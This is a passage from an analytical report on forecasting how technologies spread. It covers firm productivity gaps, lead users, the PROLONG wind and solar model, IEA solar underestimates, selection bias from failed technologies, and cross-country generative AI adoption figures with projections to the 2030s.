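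The reasons are less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *The Best versus the Rest*, suggests that technology may be spreading more slowly because weaker firms find it increasingly expensive to move from an economy based on production to one based on ideas. A company can buy the same software as its leading rival but may be unable to hire people who know how to reorganise the business around it. New competitors may also find it harder to enter markets, which lets weak firms survive without improving. Alternatively, digital markets may give the best firm most of the customers, so that other firms could copy its methods and still not match its sales per worker.

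Some evidence supports the explanation based on competition. *The best vs the rest* (2017), a summary for the OECD by Andrews and colleagues, reports that the gap grew much more in industries where governments had been slowest to remove barriers to competition. This is a correlation, and industries that resist such reforms may be unusual in other ways.

The database behind these figures also covers small and young firms poorly. Multinationals can book profits in whichever country taxes them least, which may make some of their subsidiaries look far more productive than they are. The most important weakness for forecasting is that a productivity gap can exist without an adoption gap. Nearly all firms in an industry could be using a technology while the leaders gain far more from it than the others, much as most British engineering firms could own computer-controlled tools that made only a small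 part of the industry's output. Forecasters could then use the leaders' adoption to predict accurately what other firms will buy, but they would overestimate what those firms will earn from it if they relied on the leaders' profits.

### From pioneer places to the rest of the country

Technologies also spread from the places where inventors develop them. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of new technologies*, traced this spread in the United States through the jobs that new technologies create. They searched patents for phrases describing new technologies, used companies' calls with investors to identify which technologies mattered to business, and then searched job advertisements for those phrases. An advertisement for a cloud computing job in Denver, for example, would be evidence that the technology had reached Denver.

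Two areas, Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, which runs roughly from Boston to Washington, produced 56 percent of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. Hiring spread outwards as the technologies matured, but took around 50 years to disperse fully. Early jobs went mostly to highly skilled people, and later ones required less skill on average. The skilled jobs spread most slowly and remained centred in the pioneer places for decades.

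The 50-year figure is a rough extrapolation, because online job advertisements have existed only since the 1990s. The jobs a technology creates also spread differently from its use. An accountant in Nebraska can use cloud software every day without any company in the state advertising for a cloud engineer. A forecaster can therefore expect customers in other regions to adopt a technology long before those regions have their share of the well-paid work it creates.

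Some firms spread technology abroad by using it in their own foreign subsidiaries. Mansfield's review describes a study of American multinationals that found these transfers sped up over time. About 27 percent of the technologies they transferred to subsidiaries in developed countries in the 1960s were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent between 1969 and 1978. For a technology that spreads this way, the plans of a few large companies may predict when it will reach a country better than that country's past adoption delays.

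### Users who need a product before it exists

The leaders discussed so far adopted technologies that already existed, but companies developing new products would like to know what customers will want before there is anything to adopt. Von Hippel (1986), in *Lead Users*, argued that most customers lack the experience to judge very new products, especially in fields that change quickly. He proposed studying lead users, whose strong needs will become common in the market months or years later. Because they cannot buy what they need, they often try to build it themselves.

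Urban and von Hippel (1986) tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, the plates that hold and connect a computer's chips. Experts told them that the field was moving toward fitting more components onto each board. They surveyed 136 users and identified 38 who were ahead of this trend and dissatisfied with the software on sale. Of those 38, 87 percent had built their own design systems, compared with 1 percent of the others.

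A few of the lead users then worked with the researchers to design a new system on paper. When a representative sample of users compared it with the systems they had and the best one on the market, nearly 80 percent ranked the new design first, so other users shared the lead users' needs. However, they were ranking a description, not buying a product. In a later comparison at the manufacturer 3M, ideas developed with lead users had expected sales about eight times as high as those from the company's usual methods, but these figures were mostly managers' forecasts rather than actual sales.

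Lead users differ from people who merely buy first. The first buyer of an expensive new phone may be rich or enjoy novelty, and neither trait will spread to everyone else. A lead user might be an engineer who writes software because the available programs can't handle a crowded circuit board. Other engineers will face the same problem when their own boards become as crowded. Sales figures may not include this engineer, who wrote the software instead of buying it.

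Choosing the trend is difficult because von Hippel's definition of lead users refers to needs that will later become general, which nobody can confirm in advance. Urban and von Hippel relied on experts who correctly predicted that circuit boards would become denser. If the experts had been wrong, the same method would have selected engineers with a rare problem. Even when the trend is right, lead users can describe what a product should do but have no special knowledge of how many other firms will buy it or how soon.

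## How accurate are these forecasts when tested, and what do the tests miss?

In tests on past data, forecasts that draw on many countries or products are usually more accurate than forecasts that extend a single curve. Their errors range from about a tenth of the true figure to more than half, depending on the method and how far ahead the forecast is. The tests are also a poor guide to whether a new technology will spread at all, because most of them use technologies that had already spread.

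### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A forecaster who fits a curve to past adoption chooses its speed, midpoint and ceiling after seeing the data, so a close fit mainly shows that the formula is flexible enough to match them. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, fitted two curves to solar power's share of the world's electricity up to 2015 and extended both to 2023. The exponential curve reached 12 percent, eight times the logistic curve's 1.5 percent. The actual share was 5.3 percent.

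An exponential curve has a constant percentage growth rate, so it overshoots once actual growth falls below that rate. A logistic curve can also overshoot if the forecaster fits it before the data show any sign of a slowdown, or level off too soon if the forecaster fits it during a pause in growth.

Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, describe research in which sales of many products grew rapidly, dropped for several years and then returned to their earlier peak. In the logistic and Bass curves, growth switches from speeding up to slowing down at most once, so neither curve can reproduce this drop and recovery. The paper also reports that really new household products took an average of ten years to take off.

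A hindcast is a fairer test because it gives the method only the data available at a past date. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) compared fitting with forecasting in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. When they fitted Bass curves to the complete sales records of 21 products, the typical error was 14 percent of a product's average yearly sales. When they forecast the same sales using only data from older products, their best methods were off by about 50 percent. The error grew because, although a Bass curve could describe these products fairly well, the forecasters could not tell in advance which curve to use.

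### How PROLONG works

Jakhmola and colleagues built a model called PROLONG to forecast the world's wind and solar power from the records of countries that adopted them early. They had found that wind and solar power start at different times in different countries but then grow in broadly similar ways. Growth speeds up at first, then stays fairly steady for a long period, with pulses that often follow policy changes.

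The researchers first use an algorithm to find each country's take-off, the earliest year in which the trend shows a clear and statistically convincing upward bend. They discard the data from before that year because trial projects and early failures are of little use for predicting later growth. The typical country took off when wind supplied 0.8 percent of its electricity, or solar 1 percent, but for solar the middle half of countries ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 percent. A single threshold for all countries, like the 5 percent that Bloomberg used for electric cars, would hide that variation. By 2023, wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90.

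Next, the researchers fit a logistic curve to each country's data after take-off. They keep the speed, b, and the peak growth rate, G, which is the number of percentage points that the technology gains in its fastest year. On a logistic curve,

G = bK / 4

where K is the ceiling. A curve with a speed of 0.3 and a ceiling of 20 percent gains 1.5 points in its fastest year, and so does a curve with a speed of 0.2 and a ceiling of 30 percent. A few years of data from the steep part may not show which of the two a country is on, but they do show the 1.5 points. Jakhmola and colleagues found accordingly that estimates of K shifted a great deal as new data arrived, while estimates of G were fairly stable. For the forecast they use only countries that appear to be at least halfway to their ceilings.

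Predicting the world total from these countries is harder, because the total also depends on when the other countries start and how large they are. With only one real world to learn from, the researchers simulated 13,000 worlds for each technology. Each has 150 countries, scaled to the sizes of real ones, with different take-off years. Adoption in each country follows either one logistic curve or two in succession, with random noise added. The researchers then cut these histories short at various dates and recorded what a forecaster would have known at the time: the advanced countries' speeds and peak growth rates, their number, and their share of the world market.

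The researchers trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on simulated data to predict the later path of global adoption from early signs. When they enter real data, it produces a range of values for the speed and peak growth rate of global adoption. They then use the technology's current share of electricity to locate the world on the growth curve, which gives a set of possible paths with probabilities.

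### How well PROLONG did

The table shows the forecasts for 2023 that each method made from data up to 2015.

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, central forecast | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| PROLONG, middle half of its range | 7.1–8.8% | 3.6–6.3% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

PROLONG's central forecast was about 11 percent too high for wind and 9 percent too low for solar. That is a good result for eight years ahead, but two numbers are not much evidence, because a method can easily come close to both. For example, the geometric mean of the two simple forecasts would have given 8.1 percent for wind and 4.2 percent for solar, which is nearly as close, though nobody had a reason to calculate it in 2015.

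The tests over many starting years are more convincing. Jakhmola and colleagues report that for forecasts 1 to 30 years ahead, PROLONG's average error was typically below 0.5 on their scale, while the exponential and logistic curves often exceeded 1.0. PROLONG's errors could still be large. On the usual definition of that scale, which divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, 0.5 means a forecast two-thirds too high or 40 percent too low, and 1.0 means a forecast three times the outcome or a third of it.

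The researchers also tested the method on mobile phones between 2002 and 2020, efficient gas-fired power plants between 1987 and 2020, and nuclear power between 1964 and 1990. In each case, its errors were smaller than those of curves fitted to the world total or separate national curves added together. The advantage was greatest in the early and middle stages of diffusion. Phones are useful to include because they spread mostly through private purchases, whereas governments played a large part in the spread of nuclear power. But the nuclear test stops in 1990, so it leaves out the long decline in nuclear power's share of electricity that followed.

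These hindcasts were not entirely blind, because their results also helped to choose the model. Jakhmola and colleagues trained three versions, in which countries had one growth pulse, two pulses or a mixture, and for each technology they kept the version that did best in the hindcasts. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, Jakhmola says that the model, given only data from 2015, "correctly predicts what has happened since then". A forecaster in 2015 with the same data would not have known which version to pick.

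### What PROLONG can't forecast

For 2030, PROLONG's central forecast is that onshore wind will supply 13.4 percent of the world's electricity and solar 12.3 percent. More than 130 countries have pledged to triple renewable capacity by that year, a target near the model's 95th percentile, which implies roughly a one in twenty chance of meeting it. For 2050, the central forecasts are 26 percent for wind and 21 percent for solar, but the 90 percent ranges are very wide, at 16 to 47 percent for wind and 10 to 47 percent for solar.

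The 2050 figures depend heavily on the ceiling, which PROLONG calculates as 4G/b from its estimates of peak growth (G) and speed (b). Jakhmola and colleagues warn against treating this implied ceiling as firm. In the scenario they built to match their central forecast, solar levels off at 21 percent and has almost reached that level by 2050, so the central forecast for that year is nearly the same as the implied ceiling.

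The model also can't predict a sudden break with past trends, such as a war that cuts off a country's gas supply. The researchers expect industry forecasts to be more accurate than the model for the next few years, because they use lists of projects companies have already planned.

Early adopters seem to be a fair guide to how fast wind and solar can grow at their peak. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, found that in countries where growth had stabilised, wind's share of the electricity supply had grown by about 0.8 percentage points a year at its fastest, and solar's by about 0.6. Later adopters generally went through the stages of adoption faster, but their maximum growth was no higher. By the formula above, that combination implies a lower ceiling for later adopters, as with cars in Britain and Japan.

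### Why official forecasts of solar power were too low

PROLONG also came closer to the actual figures than the International Energy Agency's main scenarios from the same years. A study at LUT University in Finland, reported in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), examined every edition of the agency's yearly outlook published from 1993 to 2022. It found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated renewables, and solar most of all.

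*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a recurring flaw in the scenarios. In the IEA's central scenario, annual solar installations stayed at about their current level. Installations then grew, and the next edition started from the higher level but again kept it roughly constant. The error adds up quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that the world installs 100 gigawatts this year and installations grow by 25 percent a year. Over the next ten years, the world would add about 4,200 gigawatts, while a forecast of constant installations would give 1,000.

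The IEA can reply that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The central scenario assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired, so it left out the effect of new ones. PROLONG is based on data from countries whose policies did change, so its paths include the usual effect of new policies without specifying them. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know what will probably happen. The IEA's forecasts of access to electricity were too pessimistic largely because they also left out new policies.

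But the assumption about policy can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts made without it were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that companies would install 124 to 157 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2021, and later raised that range to 160 to 209 gigawatts. The firm acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it.

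It is unclear how much a forecaster should add to the IEA's current figures to correct for its past underestimates. The agency's 2024 central scenario for solar was above PROLONG's 75th percentile. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast of renewable electricity in 2030 by almost 850 terawatt-hours, or about 5 percent, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports. The agency expected companies to build less capacity, and grid operators to switch off wind and solar plants more often when the grid could not use their output. A forecaster who assumes that the IEA's figures are still as far too low as they were in 2010 could now overestimate growth.

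### Do other countries' data improve a forecast?

Marketing researchers have tested more directly whether one country's adoption helps to predict another's. Van Everdingen and Aghina (2003), in *Forecasting the international diffusion of innovations*, used a 1999 survey that asked more than 44,000 households in the 15 European Union countries when they first got a mobile phone and home internet access. Their model starts with rough guesses about each country, taken mostly from studies of earlier products, and corrects them each year with new figures. It also lets adoption in one country encourage adoption in the others. The researchers compared it with a version without this influence and with ordinary Bass curves fitted to each country separately.

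| Average error | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet: separate Bass curves | 14% | 27% | 39% |
| Internet: yearly correction, countries isolated | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| Internet: yearly correction, countries linked | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Mobile phones: separate Bass curves | 13% | 24% | 32% |
| Mobile phones: yearly correction, countries isolated | 8% | 17% | 25% |
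| Mobile phones: yearly correction, countries linked | 7% | 15% | 23% |

Most of the improvement came from sensible starting guesses and regular correction, and linking the countries added only a little. Treating the European Union as one market without borders gave worse forecasts than treating its members as isolated, so a neighbour's adoption was useful evidence but could not replace data on a country's own. The starting guesses could still be far off. The first forecast for internet access in Sweden was much too slow, and by 1999 the corrections had raised Sweden's coefficient of imitation by 52 percent and lowered Luxembourg's by 27 percent.

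A method can pass a three-year test like this one and still be badly wrong about where adoption will stop. Van Everdingen and Aghina assumed that home internet access would eventually reach every household above the European poverty line, which gave a ceiling of 79 percent in Sweden, 66 percent in the United Kingdom and 44 percent in Portugal. These ceilings were far too low, since 93 percent of people in high-income countries are online today. But raising or lowering them all by a quarter left the three-year error at about 17 or 18 percent, because adoption was still so far below the ceilings that changing them made almost no difference.

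In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam (2001) drew four principles from earlier research. One is to judge a diffusion model by its short-term forecasts. That is reasonable for speed, but in the European case following it would have meant accepting a model with the wrong ceiling. The other three are that no single model is best for every technology, that simpler models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that it is hard to improve on a fixed ceiling estimated from the data. Early data are a poor guide to the ceiling, but if the ceiling instead depends on factors such as income and prices, the forecaster has to predict those too.

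PROLONG is an exception to the rule about simplicity because it is far more complicated than the curves it beat. But its complexity lies in combining many countries' records, and its final curve for the world is an ordinary logistic. *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries* also found that pooling made predictions substantially more accurate, especially in the first years after a product reached a new country.

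### Which similar product should a forecaster copy?

Before a product goes on sale anywhere, there is no leading country to base a forecast on, so companies often use the way an older product spread instead. Managers at one company had to decide whether satellite television would spread like colour television in the 1960s or like cable in the 1980s. They chose cable, and the forecast turned out well, but researchers could check it against only five observations.

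Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran ran a larger test with American consumer electronics. They estimated Bass coefficients for 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders and fax machines, and used those estimates to forecast 21 later products, such as digital cameras and smartphones.

| Source of the Bass coefficients | Average error |
|---|---|
| Published average for 13 older electronics products | 103% |
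| One of the 23 products, chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar product | 65% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| The best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |

The researchers scored similarity on 13 traits, including price, portability and whether a small business would use the product. Using the most similar product was still not significantly better than picking one at random. Averaging several products helped much more, and five or six gave most of the benefit. Copying the adoption curve of a single leading country is much like copying that of a single product, so a forecaster would probably do better to average several early adopters.

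Even the averages were often wrong because the market had changed. The later products had much higher coefficients of imitation, so forecasts based on older products underestimated their growth. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, or that prices fell faster. A standard correction would help, but Muller and Peres note that studies disagree about whether new generations of a technology spread faster than old ones.

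In practice, the errors would probably have been even larger. The researchers took each product's ceiling from its later sales, which nobody would have known at launch. They also left out possible analogies that had fewer than five years of sales figures or a sales pattern that the Bass model could not fit sensibly. They argue that a manager would have excluded such odd cases too. But the new product may itself turn out to be an odd case, which the manager can't know in advance.

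### Technologies that stayed with their early adopters

A dataset has selection bias when it is more likely to include technologies that succeeded than those that failed. Omitting technologies that became popular or prestigious in a leading country but did not spread is more troublesome than omitting those that never left a laboratory, since few people would mistake the latter for a sign of the future.

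The early adopters of nuclear power were a poor guide to its spread in most of the world. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had nuclear plants supplying electricity by the end of the 1950s, and France later came to get most of its electricity from them. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350. Construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl strengthened public opposition. South Korea followed the early adopters, but most countries did not, and only about thirty have nuclear power stations today.

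Supersonic airliners spread even less. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Airlines in several countries had taken options to buy it, but only the British and French national airlines did. It used a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Both airlines retired it in 2003 without a supersonic successor.

In the early 1980s, France's state telephone company began giving households terminals for Minitel, a network that ran over the telephone line. Millions of people used it to look up phone numbers, book train tickets, check bank accounts and chat. Attempts to sell the system abroad mostly failed, and it closed in 2012. Japan's i-mode, a service for reading email and simple websites on mobile phones, also succeeded mainly at home. The operator NTT DoCoMo launched it in 1999, and it had about 40 million subscribers within a few years.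 Operators in several European countries licensed it but attracted far fewer customers, and smartphones later replaced it.

Minitel and i-mode can also count as successes, depending on what was forecast. A visitor to France in 1990 who predicted that people elsewhere would book tickets from home through a screen was right, as was a visitor to Japan in 2002 who predicted that people everywhere would read email on their phones. They would have been wrong only if they had expected others to use the same systems. Leaders may therefore be a better guide to what people will want to do than to which product they will use to do it. This also means researchers can change a technology's success rate by defining it more broadly or narrowly.

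### How missing failures distort the odds

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that 100 technologies became popular in leading countries, and 40 of them went on to spread worldwide. A researcher assembles a dataset from official statistics. Statisticians kept long records of nearly all the technologies that spread but of few that didn't, so the dataset contains 38 of the 40 successes and only 7 of the 60 failures. In the dataset, 38 of 45 technologies spread, or 84 percent, compared with the true figure of 40 percent.

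If the forecaster knew how much likelier a success was to enter the dataset, the correction would be simple:

true odds = odds in the dataset / relative chance of inclusion

The dataset contains 38 successes and 7 failures, so the odds of success are about 5.4. A success had a 95 percent chance of being included and a failure about 12 percent, which made successes about 8.1 times as likely to be included. Dividing 5.4 by 8.1 gives odds of 0.67, which matches the true success rate of 40 percent. In practice nobody knows how much more likely successes are to be included, and a forecaster who guessed four times would get a corrected rate of 58 percent.

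The bias carries over into forecasts of how many people will use a new technology. Suppose that technologies that spread reach 80 percent of people on average, while the others stop at 5 percent. A forecaster who trusts the dataset would expect an average of 68 percent, when the true odds imply 35 percent. The dataset may still be fairly good evidence of how fast a technology spreads once it has started, because that question concerns only the successes.

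Real datasets leave out failed technologies in several ways. PROLONG's tests used technologies that had largely completed their spread, and Jakhmola and colleagues left out offshore wind because too few countries had adopted it for a sufficient sample. This was sensible for estimating growth rates, but it removed a technology that some leaders had adopted and most countries had not. In their study of diffusion speeds, Greene and colleagues kept only the national series that a logistic curve fitted well, which tends to exclude technologies that rose and then collapsed.

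Better statistics about the past will not fully fix these tests, because researchers who choose which old technologies to include already know which ones succeeded. AI models can have the same advantage. Vartanova and colleagues asked Americans and two AI language models to rate 65 consumer products on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, and then used the ratings to predict the share of people who owned each product. Predictions from the human ratings were off by 12.0 percentage points on average, and those from the better AI model's ratings by 7.1. But the models were trained on texts written after most of the products had succeeded or failed, which may have influenced their ratings. Neither set of ratings predicted changes in ownership between 2022 and 2025 better than assuming no change.

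Vartanova and colleagues also published predictions for eleven products launched in 2025 and 2026, giving the share of people who will own each one in 2027. The test is small and covers a short period, but they chose the products before the results were known, so any that fail will count against the forecasts.

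## Does the spread of AI across countries follow earlier technologies?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, became available in most of the world almost at once, whereas some countries had to wait for electricity and telephones. Its use is still very uneven, in a pattern most like the early spread of mobile phones. Rich countries are well ahead of poor ones, but the country that did most to develop the technology doesn't lead in using it.

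### The newest figures

The widest set of country estimates comes from Microsoft, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) report the latest results, for the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the earlier results.

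| Share of working-age people using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North (rich industrial countries) | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
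| Global South (developing countries) | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Microsoft estimates each country's generative AI use from anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, scaled up using the country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion* because comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States. The scaling is least reliable where Microsoft has few users. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the figures for some countries are just regional averages, and estimates for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain.

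Other methods give similar levels of use for rich countries. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins, Descubes and colleagues, 2026) counted visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in up to 37 countries, most of them rich. In the last quarter of 2025, an average of 27 percent of the population visited in a given month, compared with 30 percent in Microsoft's estimates for the same countries. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.78. Surveys find somewhat more users. ITIF (2026) reports that 36.8 percent of individuals in OECD countries said they had used generative AI in 2025, but this can include people who used it only once that year.

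Estimates of how fast AI use is growing differ by method. Measured by web traffic, use in Singapore rose from 36 to 63 percent of the population during 2025. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the first edition of its estimates, already put Singapore at 58.6 percent, and its figure for the second half of 2025 was only about two points higher. Different time windows probably explain part of the gap. Microsoft's 2025 figures count anyone who used AI once in six months, while the web-traffic figures are monthly averages. A person who goes from using a chatbot twice a year to using it every week therefore raises the web-traffic figure but not Microsoft's.

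The disagreement about poorer countries is larger. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) uses web traffic to estimate the share of internet users who visited ChatGPT in April 2025.

| Countries by income | Internet users who use ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | 24% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

Dividing Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025 by internet access suggests that about 25 percent of internet users in the Global North and 20 percent in the Global South used AI. The first number is close to the 24 percent that Liu and colleagues found, but the second is about four times their figures for middle-income countries. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure but doesn't affect the lower-middle-income one. Website data also miss much mobile app use, and people in poorer countries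 mostly go online by phone. Microsoft has to infer what phone users do from activity on its own platforms. Estimates of AI use in developing countries, and of the gap between them and rich countries, are therefore uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### Does the country that develops AI lead in using it?

The United States develops most of the leading AI models but ranked only 21st in AI use in the second quarter of 2026. It had slipped from 23rd to 24th during 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*. The United States also lagged in adopting mobile phones, but it was well ahead of most countries in the early years of the internet.

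A likely reason for the difference is that someone going online in 1995 needed a local provider, a telephone line and a computer, and Americans had more of all three. OpenAI can serve customers in Dublin and Chicago through the same website, so being near the inventor gives people little advantage.

The countries leading in AI use are unusual. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are small, rich and urban, almost everyone there is online, and both governments promote AI heavily. Most residents of the Emirates are also foreigners, many of whom came there to work. Their experience shows that nearly three-quarters of a country's working-age people can start using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, but it is weak evidence that Americans or Indians will do the same.

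### Do the early rankings persist?

The top 25 countries were the same in the first quarter of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and the top ten were still the same in the second quarter. This stability is unsurprising over less than a year, particularly because Microsoft scales each country's figures by things that change slowly, such as internet access.

The order in which countries have adopted AI only partly matches the order for earlier technologies. Norway and Singapore, both early adopters of AI, were also early with other digital technologies. But Finland, which led in mobile phones, was not among the top 25 countries in AI use, and Japan, which opened the first cellular network, ranked 48th in early 2026.

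South Korea rose from 25th place to 12th in AI use in about a year. Microsoft links this to language, because use surged after August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Models had also improved in Japanese. On a common test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 answered about 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese, 20 points less than in English. A model from 2024 answered about 80 percent correctly, and the gap shrank to 9 points. The share of people in Japan who use AI then grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that it reached 24.7 percent in the second quarter.

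The timing doesn't prove that language was the cause, since the new models were also better in English and new government policies took effect in Japan over the same period. Microsoft's first edition gives broader evidence that language matters. It found lower use in countries whose main languages have little digital text to train models on, even after adjusting for income and internet access. If language is an important barrier, a single new model can change a country's position far faster than rising incomes could. Developing countries may also adopt different tools from those the leading countries use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends cheap "small AI" tools that are built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages.

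### Is the gap between rich and poor countries closing?

The gap between the North and the South in the share of people using AI grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second half, 12.1 in early 2026 and 12.6 in the second quarter. Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, but the share in the North has stayed at about 1.8 times the share in the South throughout.

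One would expect the gap in percentage points to grow early on even if the South were following the North's curve a few years later, because the North would reach the steep part first. Logistic curves fitted to Microsoft's figures since early 2025, with each group's internet access as its ceiling, give a speed of about 0.29 a year in the North and 0.24 in the South. The South may therefore be adopting AI more slowly as well as later, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

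The South's delay in adopting AI is short by historical standards. Microsoft's figures put it between one and three and a half years, since the North had already passed the South's current share of 16.2 percent in the first half of 2025 and ChatGPT only opened in November 2022. Developing countries were more than 13 years behind in internet use. But the AI delay is likely to grow, because at its recent pace of about 0.7 percentage points a quarter, the South would need another four and a half years to reach the North's present level.

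### Available everywhere, used by few

According to Fink and colleagues, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release. By their kind of measure, its adoption lag was close to zero, compared with a mean of six years for the internet and 49 for electricity. OpenAI didn't have to build anything in these countries because people could use computers and phones they already owned. They could also try ChatGPT for free.

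However, a technology can have a few users in every country and still be rare in some of them. Liu and colleagues' 0.7 percent is a share of internet users, and less than a quarter of people in low-income countries were online in 2025. So only about one person in 600 in these countries was using ChatGPT's website two and a half years after it opened. Early availability predicted adoption poorly, much as mobile coverage did for internet use in Africa.

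Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South reflects unequal access to an older technology, the internet. In Microsoft's figures, 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Among people who are online, about 32 percent in the North and 25 percent in the South use AI. If the South had the North's internet access and its share of internet users who use AI stayed the same, the gap in AI use across the whole population would shrink from 12.6 percentage points to about 6.6. This calculation is partly circular because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use.

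Depth of use appears more equal across countries than adoption share. In April 2025, the average internet user visited the 60 most popular AI tools 1.9 times a month in high-income countries, 0.5 times in upper-middle-income countries and 0.4 times in lower-middle-income ones. Dividing these averages by the share who use ChatGPT gives roughly eight or nine visits per user in all three groups. This estimate is crude because it counts visits to other tools but only ChatGPT's users. Still, the similarity contrasts with the wide gaps in depth of use for electricity.

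Visits per user do not seem to be converging across countries, although Liu and colleagues write that they are. In their own figures, visits per user rose by 56 percent over the year in high-income countries and by 41 to 44 percent elsewhere. There is also reason to expect later users in poor countries to use AI less, because the first users are probably richer and better educated, as Kenya's first electricity customers were.

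Visits are a poor measure of how deeply people use AI, since a one-line question and an afternoon of programming can each count as one visit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have it, but its data cover only individual plans. According to Nam's summary of Microsoft's results, users in the South concentrate more on learning and skills, while those in the North more often use AI for shopping, looking things up and getting feedback.

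### National restrictions and built-in AI

Governments can block a particular AI service more easily than AI itself. An order from Italy's privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in 2023, but by early 2026 Italians used AI about as much as Germans did. China has developed its own services, several of which get more than 90 percent of their traffic from inside the country. As with the internet, early adopters elsewhere did not predict which companies would supply Chinese users.

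Adoption is harder to define when AI is built into other products. Someone who reads an AI summary above ordinary search results might report using generative AI in a survey, but Mollins and colleagues would not count that person as a user. If every phone and search engine comes with AI, the adoption share could approach the share of people online without anyone deciding to adopt it. Households, by contrast, knew whether they had an electricity connection. Forecasters of AI use therefore have to specify whether they count only people who deliberately open an AI tool.

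### When will half the world use AI?

Microsoft's worldwide share rose by one percentage point in the latest quarter, to 18.8 percent. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach 50 percent in early 2034, nearly eight years later.

The alternative is an S-curve. Internet access is an obvious candidate for the ceiling, and about 76 percent of the world's population is online. With a ceiling K, the time the logistic takes to climb from a share Y₀ to a share Y₁ is

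t = [ln(Y₁ / (K − Y₁)) − ln(Y₀ / (K − Y₀))] / b

The rise from 17.8 to 18.8 percent in one quarter implies a speed, b, of about 0.29 a year. At that speed, going from 18.8 to 50 percent would take about six years. A more pessimistic forecaster might expect only people with basic digital skills to use AI. Microsoft estimates that 70 percent of people in the North and 48 percent in the South have these skills, or about 53 percent worldwide.

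| Assumption | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2034 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point a quarter | 27% | 35% | 51% | early 2034 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 76% | 28% | 39% | 58% | mid-2032 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 53% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 2036 |

The three forecasts are almost the same for 2028, so the choice of curve hardly matters for the next two years. The growth rate of use matters much more. Using Microsoft's average growth since early 2025, instead of its growth in the latest quarter, moves the date for the 76 percent ceiling from 2032 to 2033. The web-traffic figures for mostly rich countries, which rose from 18 to 28 percent in a year, imply a speed of about 0.59 if their ceiling is 90 percent. At that speed, the world would reach 50 percent in 2029.

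Data from later quarters can show which of these assumptions is wrong. With a ceiling of 76 percent, the quarterly gain should rise to about 1.3 points by mid-2028. With a ceiling of 53 percent, it should peak at about 1.1 points early that year and then decline. Gains above 1.2 points for several quarters in a row would count against both the straight line and the lower ceiling. If gains fell well below one point while fewer than 25 percent of people used AI, the straight line and both S-curves would be too optimistic. A change in Microsoft's method could produce either pattern, so a forecaster should check the pattern against surveys.

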